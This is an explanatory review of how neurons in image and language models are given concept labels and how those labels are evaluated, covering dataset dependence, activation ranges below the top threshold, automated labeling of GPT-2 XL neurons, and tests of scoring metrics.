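The first two rows differ only in wording. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged that about half of the units got very different labels (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). In the full list, seven units are pool table detectors on ADE20K, but on Pascal they are detectors for airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and TV monitors. Eleven units are bus detectors on Pascal, but only two of them are labeled "autobus" on ADE20K. The labels for the others include bookcase, cradle and washer.

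Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold from the dataset, so changing the images can also change the threshold.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units don't explain the changes, because only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both of their labels. This check may miss some polysemantic units, because a unit can't pass for "horse" on a collection where horses cover less than 0.02% of the pixels, however strongly it responds to them.

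They found the same instability in learned directions. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one classifier on ADE20K and another on Pascal, then compared the directions learned. Both sets of classifiers recognized their concepts well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. Yet the cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept averaged only about 0.08. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. The direction learned for a concept such as "dog" therefore depends heavily on the dataset, although the two classifiers may still agree on most images, because quite different directions can give similar outputs when the units' activations are correlated.

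### Is the dataset at fault, or the focus on high activations?

Oikarinen and colleagues accept that the BERT result shows the importance of choosing a good probing dataset, but they believe it also arose because the annotators looked only at highly activating sentences. This in effect measured only precision, which ignores every sentence that fits the description but has a low activation.

A BERT neuron's label could plausibly be poor even within the dataset it came from, though "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" does not test this. If a neuron's top Quora questions are all about visas, the other visa questions in the same dataset may have ordinary values. Counting those would show that the label is poor, without a second dataset.

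This can't be the whole explanation. Network Dissection's labels also changed between ADE20K and Pascal, even though it uses IoU, which counts missed instances of a concept. A defender of Oikarinen and colleagues' view could reply that none of those labels fitted well, since the highest IoU among the five units above is 0.279. A label that matched a unit almost perfectly on one varied collection might well carry over to another. But no score computed on one collection can measure how a unit behaves on text outside it.

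### Why rotation mattered for AlexNet

In the rotation experiment on AlexNet, random directions matched far fewer concepts than real units did. This seems to conflict with the random-direction result, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Rotation experiment | BERT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network and layer | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | BERT, final layer |
| Possible patterns | A fixed list of labels | Anything an annotator noticed |
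| Evidence | All labelled pixels in the dataset | Top-activating sentences |
| Measure | Number of different concepts detected | Share of sets with a pattern |
| Result for random directions | 80% fewer than for units | 82%, against 80% for coordinates |

The difference in evidence may explain most of the conflict. In image networks, random directions looked as meaningful as single units until researchers scored both on the whole dataset. Scoring BERT's coordinates the same way might also distinguish them from random directions.

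The networks can also be expected to differ because AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, so its computation depends on which information lies on which axis. The output of a BERT layer doesn't pass through a function of this kind, so training is less likely to line up concepts with single coordinates. Scoring BERT's coordinates and random directions against the same fixed labels would show which explanation is right. Repeating the test on the neurons inside BERT's layers, which do pass through such a function, would also help.

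### Newer language models

Some later work on language models tries to avoid the illusion through its choice of units or text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word, and argues that these should behave more consistently than the neurons in the BERT study. It draws its prompts from the Pile, which combines many smaller text collections, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replicate the BERT study, because nobody interpreted the neurons separately on each collection. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum only in certain contexts, and it leaves activations below the top range for future work.

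*NeuronScope* (2026), which explains neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, pools high-activation examples from chat conversations and web pages. Pooling makes the examples more likely to cover several of a neuron's meanings, and the method counts how many it finds. But if a neuron generally activates more strongly on web pages, most of the pooled examples may come from there. Keeping separate lists for the two sources would show whether a description holds for both.

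There is some evidence that descriptions can carry over to new text. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, written from other datasets. Classifiers given only these descriptions predicted better than chance whether a feature's activations placed it in a category for agency, events or the story's world. These categories are broad, so a description could predict the right category and still be wrong about the details.

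High scores from random controls remain a problem in newer models. Shi and colleagues report training sparse autoencoders on models including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. Automated descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. This control is weaker than a purely random direction, because the rest of the autoencoder could still learn. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar failure when the language model itself is random.

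### Checking a reading

The simplest precaution is to find the neuron's top sentences in a second dataset as well, and to list the two sets separately with their activations. The original label can still be correct if the second set shows a different pattern. For example, if a neuron detects chemistry and the second dataset consists of novels, its top sentences there will have to be about something else. A better test is to find or write sentences that fit the label in the style of the second dataset, then compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on similar sentences that don't fit.

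Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with data that resembles its training data, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained only the final layer of their place classifier on each of two probing datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, using the original network's predictions as the targets. The retrained version matched those predictions on 75.7% of images when retrained on ADE20K and 63.7% when retrained on Pascal, so ADE20K is closer to the training data, though neither is very close.

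A researcher who wants to claim that single units are meaningful also needs to read the top examples for random directions in the same layer. Ideally, annotators see these shuffled together with the real units' top examples and some random sets, without knowing which is which. This takes more sets than the BERT study used, because detecting a difference between pattern rates of 80% and 60% with the usual 80% power requires about 80 sets of each kind.

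## What neurons do below the threshold

The BERT annotators compared several datasets but always read the sentences at the top of each ranking. Inputs further down can matter too, because any nonzero activation sends a signal to the next layer. Two studies of image networks looked at these lower activations. One labeled them, and the other measured how much they affect the network's output.

### Five labels for each unit

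La Rosa and colleagues extended compositional explanations to a unit's whole range of activations, working mainly with the same ResNet-18 layer and ADE20K images as Mu and Andreas. For each unit, they did the following:

1. Collect the unit's activations over the dataset and discard the zeros.
2. Sort the rest into five groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with five centre values, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
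3. Use the lowest and highest activation in each group as the limits of a range.
4. For each range, search for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the pixels whose activations fall in that range.

The activations were grouped by k-means rather than split at fixed percentiles, because percentiles could divide the activations for one concept, such as cars, between two ranges. But k-means uses only the activation values, so its boundaries may not fall where the concept changes. With ten or fifteen groups, fewer than 30% of the labels were new.

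Range 1 in the table contains the lowest activations and range 5 the highest, including the top 0.5% that Network Dissection uses. The first two rows come from a random sample of 128 units.

| | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default label, ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Default label, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Mean IoU, ResNet-18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
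| Predictions that change when the range is masked | 9.7% | 12.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 13.8% |

A default label is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, whose units can't have learned any concepts, and got default labels for every range. They concluded that the search produces default labels when activations are random, and they call ranges with these labels *unspecialized*.

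The lowest range has the highest IoU in ResNet-18 even though its labels are the least meaningful. The range and the formula cover so much of the dataset that they overlap heavily by chance. Two unrelated sets that each cover 40% of all pixels have an IoU of 0.25.

The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and the values near zero fall in the middle range, where the default labels are most common. Strongly negative activations nearly always got a more specific label, so a threshold that keeps only the highest activations of such a unit may miss concepts at the negative end.

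*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* repeated the five-range analysis with annotations from a segmentation model. The lowest range again tended to get an uninformative default label, such as "building" with human annotations or "person" with the model's. The two kinds of annotation gave the same label 86% of the time in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Many labels in the lowest range are defaults, so the higher agreement there doesn't mean the labels are better.

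An unspecialized range can still affect the output. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. But activations in the lowest range occur in nearly every image and presumably make up far more than 0.5% of the total, so a single high activation probably affects the output much more than a single low one.

### From general to specific

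In ReLU networks, labels tended to become more specific as activations rose. Low activation ranges matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues call this *progressive specialization*. They also noticed that lower activations often cover the area around the object that the highest activations cover.

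Some of this pattern could come from how the method enlarges activation maps. A ResNet-18 map in this layer typically has only 7 by 7 positions, so most pixels get interpolated values. If one position has an activation of 10 and its neighbour has 0, the pixels in between get values such as 8, 5 and 2. Every strong response therefore has a border of weaker values, even if the unit never produced them. When the strong response lies on a car, the border will often lie on the road. Labelling the original 49 positions without interpolation would show how much of the pattern remains.

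La Rosa and colleagues also inspected the 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them to be polysemantic over the full activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had reported for the highest activations. Unit 368, for example, had labels involving windmills, closets and amusement parks in different parts of its range.

The two percentages are hard to compare because a unit now counted as having a single meaning only if the labels for all five ranges were related. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing an unrelated concept, 84% of units would fail (1 − 0.69⁵). The ranges of one unit are unlikely to be independent, but testing five ranges instead of one could still produce most of the increase. The comparison also depends on how default labels were treated. About 15% of units passed, but only 7% had no default label in the lowest range, so the researchers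 can't have counted every default label against a unit.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis with the same analysis, notes that a few outliers in a group may affect how often neighbouring ranges get default labels. Better clustering could therefore change some of these figures.

### Colours at low thresholds, objects at high ones

La Rosa and colleagues also varied the usual single threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, and labelled 100 units at each setting. As they lowered the threshold, more of the labels were colours and fewer were objects.

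We should expect such a shift from the ceiling on IoU even if the unit behaves the same way at every activation level. As the mask grows from 0.5% to 20% of pixels, the highest possible IoU rises from 0.06 to 0.45 for a colour that covers 9% of pixels, and falls from 1 to 0.025 for an object that covers 0.5%.

La Rosa and colleagues rejected an explanation based on size, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. This is weak evidence if they averaged only over images that contain the concept. IoU depends on the total area across the dataset, and the average colour in Broden appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object.

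Their other comparison is more convincing. They took equal shares of activations from the top and bottom of the range and found that the labels fell into different categories. Mask size can't explain that difference, so high and low activations must lie on different kinds of pixels. But the low activations could simply be spread over whatever is common in the images, rather than representing a concept of their own.

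### How much of a unit's effect comes from the top

A label describes where a unit is active, but not how much its activity matters. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured the importance of that activity by setting each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and testing the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

They define the impact of a unit on an image x as

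I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

For each image, ΔAcc is 1/N if the network classifies the image correctly only with the unit, −1/N if it does so only without the unit, and 0 otherwise, where N is the number of images the intact network classifies correctly. ΔL is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, all divided by the intact network's total loss. The loss measures error and grows as the network gives the correct category a lower probability. A positive impact means the unit helps.

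To find how much of the effect comes from high activations, they rank the images by the unit's average activation and calculate

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top share β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. These are the averages over units:

| Images counted | First layer | Last block | All units | All units, relative to an average image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
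| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

The 100 images that activate a unit most account for only 1.5% of its total effect, and even the top 5,000 account for less than a third. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that explaining only the highest activations leaves out most of what a unit does.

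The figures don't apply directly to Network Dissection, which keeps the top 0.5% of positions rather than of images. Each map has 49 positions, so the ones it keeps could come from as many as a quarter of the images. Its masks may therefore cover parts of many images that rank well below the top by average activation.

The same table supports using high thresholds. In the last block, which researchers label most often, an image in the top 0.2% matters ten times as much as an average one. Across all units, an image in the top 0.2% matters about 17 times as much as an average image from the bottom half. Someone who can look at only 100 images should therefore start with the highest activations. The default labels also suggest that the lowest activations may not represent a specific concept, however large their combined effect.

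This defence is weaker for the activations in between. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of unit 136, in the last block, into eight equal bands and plotted the image categories in each. The highest bands contained mostly snow and skiing, while lower ones contained many dogs and similar animals. The dogs form a recognizable group that someone looking only at the top images would miss. For unit 140, the bands contained different kinds of birds, so a label based on the top images would be too narrow but not misleading.

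### Does the measure exaggerate the role of low activations?

Setting a unit to zero can overstate the importance of ordinary inputs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on 1% of images and 1 on all the others, and the effect of ablating it is proportional to the change in its activation. The top 1% of images account for 4.8% of the total effect if the unit is set to zero, but 50% if it is set to its mean of 1.04. The constant activation of 1 gives the next layer no information about the image, but removing it disturbs the network on every image.

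The choice matters much less if activations tail off gradually from zero. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that activations across ImageNet have a single peak and taper off smoothly. An exponential distribution is a simple model of such a tail. If the effect of ablation is proportional to the change in activation, setting an exponentially distributed unit to zero attributes a share of β(1 − ln β) to the top β of images. Here is how that compares with the results for ResNet-50:

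| Images counted | Measured, all units | Exponential model, set to zero | Exponential model, set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |

The model is rough but fits surprisingly well. It suggests that low activations need not play a special role to explain the low shares for the top activations. We would expect those shares if an image's impact were proportional to its activation and moderate activations were far more common than extreme ones.

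It also suggests that setting units to their means instead of zero would change the averages only slightly. The difference grows if activations are centred away from zero. If one standard deviation is added to every activation in the model, the top 0.2% of images account for 0.8% of the effect when the unit is set to zero, and still 1.7% when it is set to its mean. In both cases, nearly all of the effect comes from images outside the top 0.2%.

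Adding up absolute changes could matter more, because improvements and harms don't cancel. A unit might improve the result by 10 on each of its top 100 images and, on the other 49,900, improve it by 1 half the time and worsen it by 1 the other half. The top images would then account for only 2% of the absolute changes but for the unit's entire net benefit. The 2% figure correctly measures their share of how much the unit disturbs the output, but understates their share of what it contributes to accuracy. Publishing the signed totals alongside the absolute ones would show both.

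The loss term may also understate a unit's effect on its top images. When the network gives the correct category a probability p, a small change in that category's score changes the loss in proportion to 1 − p. The same change therefore has 50 times as much effect at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. If a unit's top images are clear examples that the network classifies confidently, removing the unit will barely affect their loss.

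So Oikarinen and Weng provide good evidence that a unit changes the output across a wide range of inputs, but weaker evidence that most of its useful effect comes from low activations.

### A weighted sum of concepts

Instead of dividing the activations into ranges, Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit with a *linear explanation*. This is a short list of concepts, each with a weight, that predicts the unit's activation on an image:

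s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c. Suppose a unit like 136 has weights of 4 for snow and 1.5 for dogs. Its predicted activation is 4 for a ski slope, 1.5 for a dog on a sofa, and 5.5 for a dog in the snow. A single formula covers both levels of activation without a threshold.

The method finds the weights in two steps. A regression that penalizes large weights first narrows thousands of concepts down to a few candidates. A greedy search then repeatedly adds the most helpful candidate, refitting the weights each time, and stops after ten concepts or when another one would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02. The probabilities come either from image labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image.

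Oikarinen and Weng compared the methods by using a second, larger SigLIP model to estimate how strongly each explanation's concepts were present in 10,000 new images, then correlating the predicted activations with the real ones. Two of the other methods label units from their top images alone. MILAN uses the top 15, and the tested version of CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. The last column shows the same comparison with estimates from CLIP, a model from a different family.

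| Method | Concepts per unit | Correlation | Correlation with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Linear explanation from labels | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear explanation from SigLIP | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

All these results are for the last block of ResNet-50. The best linear explanations have about three times the correlation of Network Dissection labels, whichever model makes the estimates. But the linear explanations have the advantage of using more concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng fitted them to the whole range of activations, which is also what the test measures. Network Dissection labels would presumably do better on a test restricted to high activations.

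A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in a unit's activations. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the network's loss on individual images moved just 7% closer to its original values than when they used the unit's mean. They attribute this partly to their tools, but they also believe that many neurons have no simple explanation. Adding lower activations to the description helps but leaves most of the unit's behaviour unexplained.

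### Can people predict the lower activations?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether seeing the images that activate a unit most and least helps people predict its response to other images. They showed online workers nine images from each extreme, then asked which of two new images activates the unit more. The main experiment covered 767 units in nine networks. When the new images also came from the extremes, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

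The researchers then repeated the test for a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, using less extreme images as the new pair. The strongly activating image came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, while the 18 reference images still came from the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower percentiles. When the reference images were synthetic pictures designed to activate the unit, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people found easiest at the extremes did not reliably stay easy with less extreme images.

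Zimmermann and colleagues take this as evidence that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour. But people could also fail because there is no concept to recognize at that activation level. Suppose a unit is a perfect butterfly detector and 0.5% of images show butterflies. An image at the 99th percentile then shows something else, and someone who understands the unit completely still has to guess. The lack of a concept at low activations would fit the default labels that La Rosa and colleagues found there.

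The researchers argue that the harder test is fair because activations have a single peak, so images from the 95th percentile should reflect the same kind of behaviour as those at the top. This may not follow, judging from Unit 136. If a few snow pictures have very high activations and many more dog pictures have moderate ones, the distribution can still taper off smoothly, but reference images of snow won't help anyone recognize the dogs.

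Later work shows that even the easy test is less informative than its scores suggest. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000). People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, when they should have had to guess. Colin and colleagues explain that people can rule out the wrong answer by comparing it with the least activating images.

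Against these baselines, ResNet-50's original score of 83% is a gain of 23 points and ViT-B/32's 80% is a gain of 26, so ViT-B/32 has the larger gain despite its lower score. The true baseline for the harder pairs could be lower, because images nearer the middle of the ranking should be harder to rule out. Measuring how much people learn from the top images would require running the same control at each percentile.

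### Ranges in language models

In language models, a neuron's highest activations may not show the concept it is most associated with. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) recorded neuron activations in Llama-3.2-3B on news articles from four categories. Articles that activated one neuron near the middle of its range were about computer chips and other core technology topics. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport and world news. Someone who read only the top examples might conclude that the neuron responds to technology companies.

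For most neurons, the activations on articles from one category formed roughly a bell curve. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each category the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean activation. They tested these ranges by trying to stop a model from recognizing one category without affecting the others. In one version they set the chosen neurons to zero on every input, and in the other they did so only when the activation fell in the category's range. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. DBPedia is a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

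| Model and dataset | Target category, all inputs | Target category, range only | Other categories, all inputs | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the ablation to a range affected the target category about as much as unrestricted ablation and did less damage to the other categories. But the ranges don't separate the categories cleanly, especially in Llama. This is partly because the ranges are wide. If two categories have bell curves of the same width with means two standard deviations apart, the range for one contains 69% of the activations for the other.

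The narrower ablation also changes fewer activations, which would reduce the damage even if the ranges were unrelated to concepts. A useful control would zero the same number of activations, using ranges of the same width that don't match the concept.

Haider and colleagues also tried replacing activations with a mean instead of zero. Replacing all of a neuron's activations this way raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 7.4 to 8.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 for setting them to zero. Ablating with a mean is therefore not always less disruptive than ablating with zero. Replacing only the activations within a range raised perplexity by less than 0.7 points.

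*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that the groups of words that activate a neuron overlap across its activation range, though the words become more alike as activation rises. These findings fit the idea of separate ranges less well. On this account, a high threshold selects the most uniform part of a neuron's response, and lowering it adds a mixture of concepts that no set of cut-offs can fully separate.

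## Testing whether a concept label predicts the neuron's activations

If a label describes a neuron well, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs. Researchers first ran this test on a large scale in 2023, using one language model to label the neurons of another.

### GPT-4 labels GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model, and then test its own labels:

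1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations, token by token, and ask for a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label alone and have it predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts. Five of them contain some of the neuron's highest activations and five are random.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

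OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran the procedure with a weaker model making the predictions, and GPT-4's labels for randomly chosen neurons averaged only 0.12. For neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35, the new labels averaged 0.23. The weaker model probably explains some of this drop, but choosing neurons for their high scores also favours those whose original labels scored high partly by chance.

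Human ratings of the labels were much more favorable than these scores. Five of the researchers looked at the activations of neurons from the better group and gave GPT-4's labels an average rating of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Treating the labels as yes/no predictions

Huang and colleagues audited the labels with the best scores. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, and read each label as a claim that the neuron has an activation above zero on text that fits the label and on nothing else. Two sets of sentences tested the two halves of this claim:

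- To find instances that the neuron misses, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence.
- To find false alarms, the researchers searched a large collection of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the label.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and dropped the wrong and ambiguous ones.

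On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fit its label (recall), and only 50% of the strings it fired on fit the label (precision). Huang and colleagues use these two terms the other way round. The mean F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels do contain information, but their predictions are often wrong. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

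The zero threshold may account for part of the low precision. GPT-4 wrote each label from a neuron's highest activations, but the test counted even weak activations as positives. A higher threshold might raise precision, but it could only lower recall, which was already poor.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This suggests that a label scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8. However, all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak, so the original score may still be informative over a wider range.

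Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to the choice of excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half the label is wrong, but the score can reflect this error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the label can still get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

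The choice of excerpts can have a large effect on the score. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.1% of excerpts, and its label fits all of these plus 1% of the others. If the neuron and the label are both treated as either on or off, their correlation over the whole collection is 0.30. But a sample of five top excerpts and five random ones has a 95% chance of containing none of the label's mistakes, in which case the measured correlation is 1.

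### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can fire on years without the model using it to work with years. OpenAI acknowledges that its method does not explain a neuron's downstream effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could cause the model to capitalize the next word or could help it count sentences.

To test for this, Huang and colleagues used *interchange interventions*, which replace a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

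They tried this on tasks involving numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. Since a single neuron may have little effect, they swapped groups of neurons, from 1% to 100% of those available, and measured how often the answer changed as predicted. They chose each group by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, or by how well the neurons' activations picked out the relevant words in the test prompts.

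The groups of neurons chosen by activation had by far the largest effect. Groups chosen by label had about the same effect as random groups, except for numbers, where their effect was somewhat larger. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept produced 80% of the full effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the answer.

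A label is meant to describe what a neuron responds to, so it can arguably be correct even if other neurons carry the same information. The lack of effect from single neurons therefore doesn't show that the labels are wrong. This argument is weaker for the groups, because neurons that responded to the concept should have resembled those chosen by activation. However, that comparison group had an advantage, because the researchers chose it using the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from general text.

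### A neuron for pets

By this time researchers were testing labels in many ways. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 of these methods fit one framework, which they call NeuronEval. Each test computes a score from two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other contains concept labels, which are numbers indicating whether the concept is present. Tests differ in how they compute the score, in who or what supplies the concept labels, in whether an input is a whole image or a single pixel or token, and in the probing dataset. A neuron's label should be tested on a different dataset from the one used to write it.

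The first example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron will agree that all three show pets and all three show animals, so both labels have perfect precision. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that "animal" is too broad, because they are animals but don't activate the neuron. Recall has the opposite weakness, since it is equally high for "pet" and for the narrower labels "dog" and "cat". IoU is highest for "pet", the correct label.

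Like Huang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues use the names precision and recall the other way round. They criticize the common practice of measuring only "recall", by which they mean asking people whether a label fits the top-activating examples.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any score should pass:

- In the *missing-labels test*, they take the correct concept and randomly change half of its yes labels to no. The result is like a label that is too narrow.
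- In the *extra-labels test*, they add yes labels to random inputs until there are twice as many. The result is like a label that is too broad.

In both cases the concept now fits the neuron worse, so the score should fall. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

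To see why many scores fail, suppose a neuron fires on exactly the eight inputs out of 10,000 that contain its concept. Every score in the table below starts at 1. The first two columns of numbers show what happens to each score in this example, and the last two show the share of real neurons whose score fell in the experiments.

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice the labels | Real neurons, missing | Real neurons, extra |
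|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9996 | 0.9992 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy hardly moves because, as in the dog example, correct rejections make up most of the count. AUROC barely reacts to missing labels because the four inputs that lose their label are few compared with the 9,992 that never had one. AUROC here treats the neuron as the detector, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC". Their "AUC" measures how well the label predicts whether the neuron fires, and it fails the extra-labels test for the same reason.

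These failures depend on how rare the concept is. For simulated neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every score except precision passes the extra-labels test, but many units fire far less often.

Of the 18 scores, only five pass both tests: correlation, F1, IoU, the area under the precision-recall curve, and cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. Two others gave unclear results. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the cosine similarity, a drawback that the tests don't detect.

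Correlation fails when half the inputs are top examples and half are random, as in the scoring of GPT-2 XL. With 25 of each, the correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra-labels test. In the example with eight extra labels among 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 25 has about a 2% chance of including at least one of the eight. Oikarinen and colleagues believe this explains how labels with scores above 0.8 could have such a low F1.

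Later tests often use a wider range of activations. In a method from the research group EleutherAI, a language model receives a label and a mixture of examples and predicts which ones activate the unit. The mixture contains activating examples from every tenth of the unit's activation range and twenty random examples that don't activate it. This should expose labels that describe only the highest activations. A label that is slightly too broad could still pass, because twenty random examples are unlikely to include a rare phrase that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit.

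The two tests remove and add labels at random, but real mistakes follow a pattern, such as using "animal" in place of "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. They regard passing as a minimum requirement, and a score could pass and still rank good labels badly.

### Neurons whose concept is known

A second experiment tested that ranking directly. Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for a known category, which serves as its correct label. The researchers scored every combination of neuron and label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, and random guessing gives a result near 0.

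| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 0.66 |

Correlation, which uses the exact activations, did better than F1 and IoU, which need a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because turning activations into yes or no discards information, and because it is hard to find one threshold setting that works for all neurons. They tuned that setting on 5% of the neurons and applied it to the rest, so tuning it separately for each neuron might have narrowed the gap.

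Metrics that avoid a threshold can still perform poorly. AUROC uses the order of all the activations and did worse than F1. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, scored only 0.09. Most inputs have neither the concept nor a high activation, and their order is mostly noise, but ranking gives it as much weight as the order of the highest activations.

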